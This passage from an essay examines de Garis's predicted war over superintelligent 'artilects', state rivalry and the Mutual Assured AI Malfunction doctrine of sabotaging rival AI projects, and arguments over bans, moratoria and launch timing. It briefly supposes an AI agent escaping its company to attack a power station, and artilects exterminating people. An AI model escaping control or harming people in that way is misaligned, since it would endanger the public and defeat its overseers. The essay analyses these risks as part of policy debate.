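There has been some violence. Besides the Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Wired reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man once linked to the protest group Stop AI. De Garis was right that people would threaten the heads of AI companies. But lone attackers are not new. Theodore Kaczynski killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against modern technology, and no movement took up arms after him. Organized groups that kill repeatedly, shelter one another and have many sympathizers would be the warning sign, and there is no good evidence of any yet.

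### A war between states

A war between countries is more plausible than the one de Garis predicts, and he gives grounds to expect it. In the draft he explains the economic reasons a country might defy a ban, and in his account of military momentum he explains why China and the United States can't let each other get ahead. States already have armies, territory and nuclear weapons, and they don't need to hide on an asteroid. But de Garis assumes that every government will turn Terran, or be replaced by a world government, before his war begins.

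*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how conflict between states might go. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Either result would threaten a rival's survival, so the rival has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the AI's training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. They argue that because every state could do this to every other, none could safely race for superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

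This is the Terran first strike with governments in place of camps, but such a war over AI could happen even if there were no Cosmists. The country building the machine doesn't have to worship it or believe it is worth more than people. It may only be afraid that its rival will build one first. The country that attacks doesn't have to object to superintelligence either, and might be building its own.

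Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace, and they recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds and warn that such a policy could make war more likely. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. A better algorithm is harder to detect than a missile launch, so a government might attack a project that was years from success or fail to notice one that was nearly finished.

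The critics seem right about the danger of mistakes. A nuclear power also knows roughly what will happen if it strikes another one, but nobody knows how a nuclear power would respond to the bombing of a data centre. It might accept the loss, attack the other side's data centres in return, or do more, in which case Braumoeller's account of how leaders drift into huge wars would apply. Even so, in most cases an attack on a data centre would lead to far fewer than billions of deaths. To kill billions, the two countries would have to keep escalating until they used weapons that would kill their own people too.

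In Fearon's terms, the United States and China have the same difficulties as de Garis's camps. Each hides what its laboratories can do, and each would find it hard to trust a promise from a rival about to become much stronger. But they have embassies and decades of experience avoiding war with each other, and their governments first held talks on AI in May 2024. In September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with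 AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

The channel for incidents could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power station, because Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But it would not reassure a government that believed its rival was months away from superintelligence. Each country would need a way to check what the other was building, and neither has yet agreed to allow this.

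## Does humanity have only two options?

De Garis gave his 1990 article the subtitle "Moral Dilemmas Concerning the Ultra Intelligent Machine". In everyday speech, a dilemma is any painful choice, but philosophers use the word more strictly. By their definition, most of what he describes is a disagreement rather than a dilemma.

### What philosophers mean by a dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, someone faces a moral dilemma if they ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. In an example from Plato, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend, who then goes mad and asks for it back. The man ought to return what he borrowed, but he also ought to protect people from harm, which clearly matters more, so the case doesn't meet this definition. Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder case, in which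 a student wanted to fight the Germans after they killed his brother in 1940, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation.

Each of de Garis's camps thinks its case is like Plato's. A Terran believes human survival overrides any duty to create artilects. A diehard Cosmist, who values one artilect at a trillion trillion people, believes the duty to create artilects overrides human survival. Neither faces a dilemma, because each is sure which duty takes priority. Their disagreement could start a war without putting anyone in a position where every choice is wrong.

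De Garis is a better candidate for facing a dilemma, and so are the listeners who told him they felt torn. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that not knowing which of two duties prevails doesn't show that neither does. Sartre's student may only have been unsure whether one more soldier would make any difference. Similarly, de Garis doesn't know whether artilects would kill people, and knowing might settle the matter for him.

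Some philosophers think genuine dilemmas are impossible. They argue that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, then you ought to do both. But in a dilemma you can't do both, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so at least one of the duties can't be real. Philosophers who believe in dilemmas reject one of these steps and cite cases like the one in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a concentration camp orders a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says both will die if she refuses. She can't rank her duties, because she has the same duty to each child.

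Refusing to build a god kills nobody, so the word "deicide" makes de Garis's dilemma look more like Sophie's than it is. If refusing did kill gods, and building artilects might kill people, both options would break the rule against killing. Without "deicide", a duty not to endanger billions of people conflicts with a reason to create something magnificent. That is much more like the case of the borrowed weapon, where one consideration may matter more than the other.

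### Two disasters and four outcomes

The choice between "deicide" and "gigadeath" also confuses extermination by artilects with a war between people. Which disaster threatens depends partly on what humanity decides and partly on whether the losing side accepts the decision:

| | The losing side accepts it | The losing side fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity decides to build** | There is no war. The artilects may help people, ignore them or exterminate them. | Billions may die in the war. If the Cosmists win, their artilects may still exterminate the survivors. |
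| **Humanity decides to refuse** | There is no war and no danger from artilects. The universe goes without them, at least for now. | Billions may die in the war. If the Terrans win, there are still no artilects. If the Cosmists win, they build them. |

A war that kills billions can follow either a decision to build artilects or a refusal to build them, so deicide and gigadeath are not mutually exclusive. In the 2001 draft, the war follows a refusal, because the Cosmists arm themselves after a worldwide ban. If the Terrans won that war, they would have committed what de Garis calls deicide and suffered gigadeath as well. Neither would happen if humanity built artilects that turned out to be kind and nobody fought over building them.

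De Garis partly recognizes this. He calls it tragic that people might avoid the risk of annihilation by artilects only by fighting a war that kills everyone, "or almost". He tells a critic that humanity would be more likely to survive such a war than an attack by artilects. He is probably right, but that is a reason to choose war only if there is no peaceful way to refuse to build artilects.

The losers of a decision about whether to build artilects still choose whether to go to war over it. People could therefore make war less likely, without first agreeing about artilects, by reaching a decision the losers could accept. For example, a ban reviewed every twenty years would give a Cosmist less reason to flee to an asteroid than the permanent ban, enforced by execution, that the Terrans in the draft threaten.

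### Is the choice binary?

"Either we build them or we don't," de Garis writes of artilects. That is true, but it leaves out when we might build them and how many. He admits that he has painted the two camps "in very stark, black and white terms, for dramatic effect", and that most people probably have a bit of both in them. He still insists that governments will eventually have to say yes or no. But a government that says no this year could say yes later, so its refusal need not lead to what he calls a cosmic tragedy, which is never building artilects.

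Near the end of the draft, he lists eight ways humanity might escape catastrophe and explains why he doesn't expect any of them. In four, the Cosmists flee into deep space, where they either die out or build artilects that leave the solar system, destroy one another or fall victim to even greater artilects. In the other four, the Terrans quickly kill every Cosmist, artilects outgrow humanity on Earth and then leave peacefully, Cosmism loses all its followers, or everyone becomes a Cyborg. Humanity doesn't vote on the question, negotiate or wait in any of the eight.

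De Garis calls the peaceful departure of the artilects "definitely a plausible scenario", then rejects it because Terran leaders would not accept the risk. That may be a reason to expect the Terrans to fight, but not to doubt that the artilects would leave. He also thinks Cosmists might build artilects in deep space that then leave. Even if each escape is unlikely, the chance that one of them happens can be high. If the eight escapes were mutually exclusive and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance that one would happen would be 80 per cent.

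### Stopping short of the artilect

One reader asked de Garis why people shouldn't stop just short of the artilect and keep the useful machines. He replied with a list of Cosmism's attractions, which explains why some people would dislike a limit but not why it would fail. He gives better reasons elsewhere. One is what he calls "creeping Cosmism", in which nearly every institution will want its computers to be "just a little smarter" to solve some problem, so machines will keep improving until an accident stops them. Another is that a limit would be hard to enforce. Even if governments spied on people who might build artilects in their basements, Cosmists could move to countries too poor to police the limit properly.

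Creeping Cosmism is a serious problem, particularly because intelligence is hard to measure on one scale. Today's AI systems are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so it isn't clear whether they are above or below the human level. A government could more easily limit something inspectors can count, such as the specialised chips that Yudkowsky and Soares want to monitor. Limiting chips would also deal with the basement problem for now, because the most capable systems need large data centres, which are hard to hide. But the same chips can do more as programming methods improve, so the limit would have to keep getting stricter.

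A Cosmist would still see a limit on machine intelligence as a refusal, since a machine below it would not be an artilect. But a limit would let people refuse to build godlike machines without giving up household robots and better medicine. It would also weaken the economic momentum that de Garis predicts, because most jobs in the industry could survive if companies kept selling useful machines below the limit.

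### A worldwide ban

De Garis thinks a worldwide ban is possible, and in his scenario every government eventually adopts one. He thinks it would later fail because the dream of artilects would attract new followers, and "only a few hundred dedicated Cosmist genii" would be enough to build them.

The history of weapons gives de Garis some support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. Other restrictions have worked better than people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In the draft, a reader mentions calls to prohibit cloning research and suggests that human cloning may be closer than artilects, but a quarter of a century later nobody is known to have cloned a person.

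Nuclear weapons are a better comparison than cloning, because cloning offers armies and companies very little, while cleverer machines offer them a great deal. Governments badly wanted nuclear weapons, but making them took rare materials and large factories that other governments could often detect. A ban on artilects might work about as well as nuclear controls have, for as long as building artilects required equipment on that scale.

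The few hundred geniuses would need such equipment too. The scientists at Los Alamos, de Garis's precedent for a secret colony, depended on plants in Tennessee and Washington State, where tens of thousands of people produced the uranium and plutonium. A secret colony would need its own source of advanced chips, or machines that could make everything it needed, and the Terrans would have good reason to ban such machines as well.

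### Building artilects somewhere else

In his 1990 article, de Garis suggested sending the Cosmists to a distant planet as a "way out of this moral dilemma". By 1997 he no longer expected a peaceful separation. Finney contrasted his view with that of Hans Moravec, who thought that AIs in space would leave Earth alone for some time while their skills matured. De Garis instead expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists and try to destroy them. In the draft, he argues that billions of Terrans would eventually invent a missile that could catch any ship, because it could accelerate harder than a human crew could bear.

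The Terrans could stop the Cosmists with the missile, but that doesn't mean they should. The better objection is that the artilects might come back, and distance would give people on Earth little warning. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.3 light years away. If artilects there killed their makers and set off at once at nearly the speed of light, the news would reach Earth only shortly before they did. At a tenth of that speed, people would have almost 39 years to prepare, but de Garis thinks they could not defeat the artilects.

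Distance would help more if artilects were indifferent to people rather than hostile. They would have another star's energy and planets to use, so they would have less reason to dismantle Earth. The first people at risk would also be volunteers. But this plan still requires building artilects, and de Garis believes this century's spacecraft could not reach another star. Anyone who wants to put artilects that far away would have to wait, perhaps for centuries.

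The Cyborg route doesn't avoid the choice either. De Garis finds it harder to judge than his other ways out, because people might follow friends who were already enjoying the benefits of changing. But rich countries could afford to change first, and in 2008 de Garis predicted that the growing number of Cyborgs would make the Terrans' first strike come sooner. Terrans consider an advanced Cyborg an artilect, so the same argument would arise over brain implants.

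### The case for waiting

In 1990, de Garis imagined the world agreeing on "a ban, or at least a moratorium". He then asked whether the ban should last forever and said no more about the moratorium. A moratorium avoids much of the problem, because people can later reverse a decision not to build artilects but couldn't reverse their own extermination.

Someone who values a vast future has reason to accept a delay that makes that future more likely. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom considers how many happy lives very advanced technology could support in the reachable part of the universe. Each year of delay in developing that technology means that some of those lives never happen, which he regards as an extremely large loss. But he concludes that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, because whether humanity eventually colonises space matters far more than how soon it starts.

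Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable, and that humanity's chance of reaching it is *p*. The expected value of going ahead at once is *p* × 1 billion years. Waiting a century would lose only one ten-millionth of that future, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises *p* by more than about one ten-millionth of its present value. If waiting could raise *p* from 90 to 91 per cent, it would be worth waiting up to almost 11 million years.

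The same calculation applies if the good future belongs to artilects. That future might also go wrong, for instance if their makers built machines that were miserable or felt nothing. Cosmists who think on a cosmic scale should therefore be the most patient people in the debate, provided people learn something useful while they wait. Otherwise humanity will face the same risk later.

Humanity might also destroy itself in some other way before it is ready. If other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year, they would have a 9.5 per cent chance over a century. Waiting another year would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.1 per cent of its current value. A chance of 80 per cent, for example, would have to rise above 80.08 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also weighs the dangers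 of launching against those of waiting. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity", and warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more risk.

A moratorium might also become permanent, because a police force that has spent fifty years hunting Cosmists may not want to review fairly whether to stop. This is a good reason to set a review date in advance and specify what evidence would justify ending the moratorium. The Statement on Superintelligence already sets conditions for lifting the ban it calls for.

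### The case against waiting too long

Over twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) made a case for going faster in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will die fairly soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure the diseases that kill most of them, including ageing.

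He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, everyone's risk of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

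(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This first model has only two options, like de Garis's dilemma, but Bostrom soon replaces it because "we may instead face a timing decision". In his next model, safety research gradually reduces the risk while people go on dying of other causes. The best delay is usually less than ten years. The longest delays make sense when research makes the machine safer at a moderate pace, because people don't need to wait long if progress is very quick, and they gain little by waiting if there is hardly any. If the risk starts out extremely high and barely falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

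Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a superintelligent system is ready, because researchers can then test the actual system. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is therefore best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before general use. He recommends launching earlier if the system keeps passing safety tests and waiting longer if it keeps failing. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example if only the careful developers stopped and the careless ones overtook them.

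Deaths during a delay matter, though they are easy to forget when thinking about the next billion years. But they don't rule out a substantial delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people would die in five years. Even if launching at once would have saved all of them, waiting five years would save more of the people now alive if it lowered the risk of extermination by four percentage points, because 4 per cent of 8 billion is 320 million.

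The surgery comparison also has a serious weakness. A patient usually decides for himself, and if he dies, the surgeon can learn from the failure. A failed superintelligence would kill people who never agreed to the risk, including healthy children, and leave nobody to learn from it. Bostrom does recognise that people's interests differ, and says that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

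Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people who are alive today. In a note that opens the forum version, he says he set aside the question of what would best reduce the risk of extinction for the sake of future generations. A reader on LessWrong worried that people would quote the paper to justify going faster, and complained that it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that his stance was correct, or that he would endorse it overall, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

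None of this helps de Garis's Cosmists much. Someone who thinks that human lives have no cosmic significance can hardly object that people will die while we wait. Bostrom's argument would appeal more to people who love their families and don't want to lose them, which is how de Garis describes many Terrans. It gives them a reason to build superintelligence, but only if the superintelligence would work for people, and de Garis's definition of an artilect excludes machines that stay obedient.

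If a less intelligent machine could cure ageing, people could have most of what Bostrom hopes for without building an artilect, and they would have less reason to hurry. Bostrom himself says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

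### If the Cosmists must win in the end

De Garis doubts that any refusal could last. He writes that there is "a kind of cosmic inevitability about the rise of the artilect". The Cosmists need to succeed only once, and somebody will try again no matter how many times the Terrans win.

This argument works if the chance of somebody building an artilect never falls. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent in each generation, despite a ban. The chance that nobody has built one after 40 generations, or about a thousand years, is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5 per cent. But suppose the ban gets easier to keep and the chance halves each generation, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Then the chance that anyone ever builds an artilect is about 19 per cent, however long humanity lasts.

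De Garis could reply that the chance of someone building artilects is more likely to rise, because better technology will let smaller groups build them. That is his strongest reason for expecting the Cosmists to win. But better technology might also help governments find those groups, and people's ambitions can change. Most societies accepted slavery for thousands of years, and now no government openly defends it.

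De Garis also makes predictions that count against inevitability. He says the Cosmists could not escape into deep space because the Terrans, with so many more brains, would win in the long run. If so, it is unclear why the same advantage wouldn't let the Terrans defeat every later attempt to build artilects. He also suggests that many alien civilizations may have destroyed themselves during the transition to artilects, because they would have discovered nuclear weapons around the same time. Some of those civilizations may never have built a single artilect.

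In 2008, de Garis wrote that building artilects would be inevitable "because we will choose to do it". This is a much weaker claim than saying we have no alternative. You might be certain that a friend will order coffee, but she could still order tea. Believing that artilects are inevitable can also help bring them about, since a general who is sure that his rival will build them has a strong reason to build them first.

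But if de Garis is right that nobody can prevent artilects forever, humanity doesn't face a moral dilemma about whether to have them, because a dilemma requires two possible choices and permanent refusal would be impossible. Nobody could commit deicide either, even in his extended sense, since the Terrans could only delay the gods. The Cosmists would not need to fight, because their side would eventually win, and de Garis never expected to live to see an advanced artilect.

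People could still decide when and how to build artilects. Fugitives on an asteroid who expected a missile at any moment would be tempted to skip their safety tests. A later generation that built artilects openly, after a long public debate and with nobody trying to kill its engineers, could take the time the tests needed.
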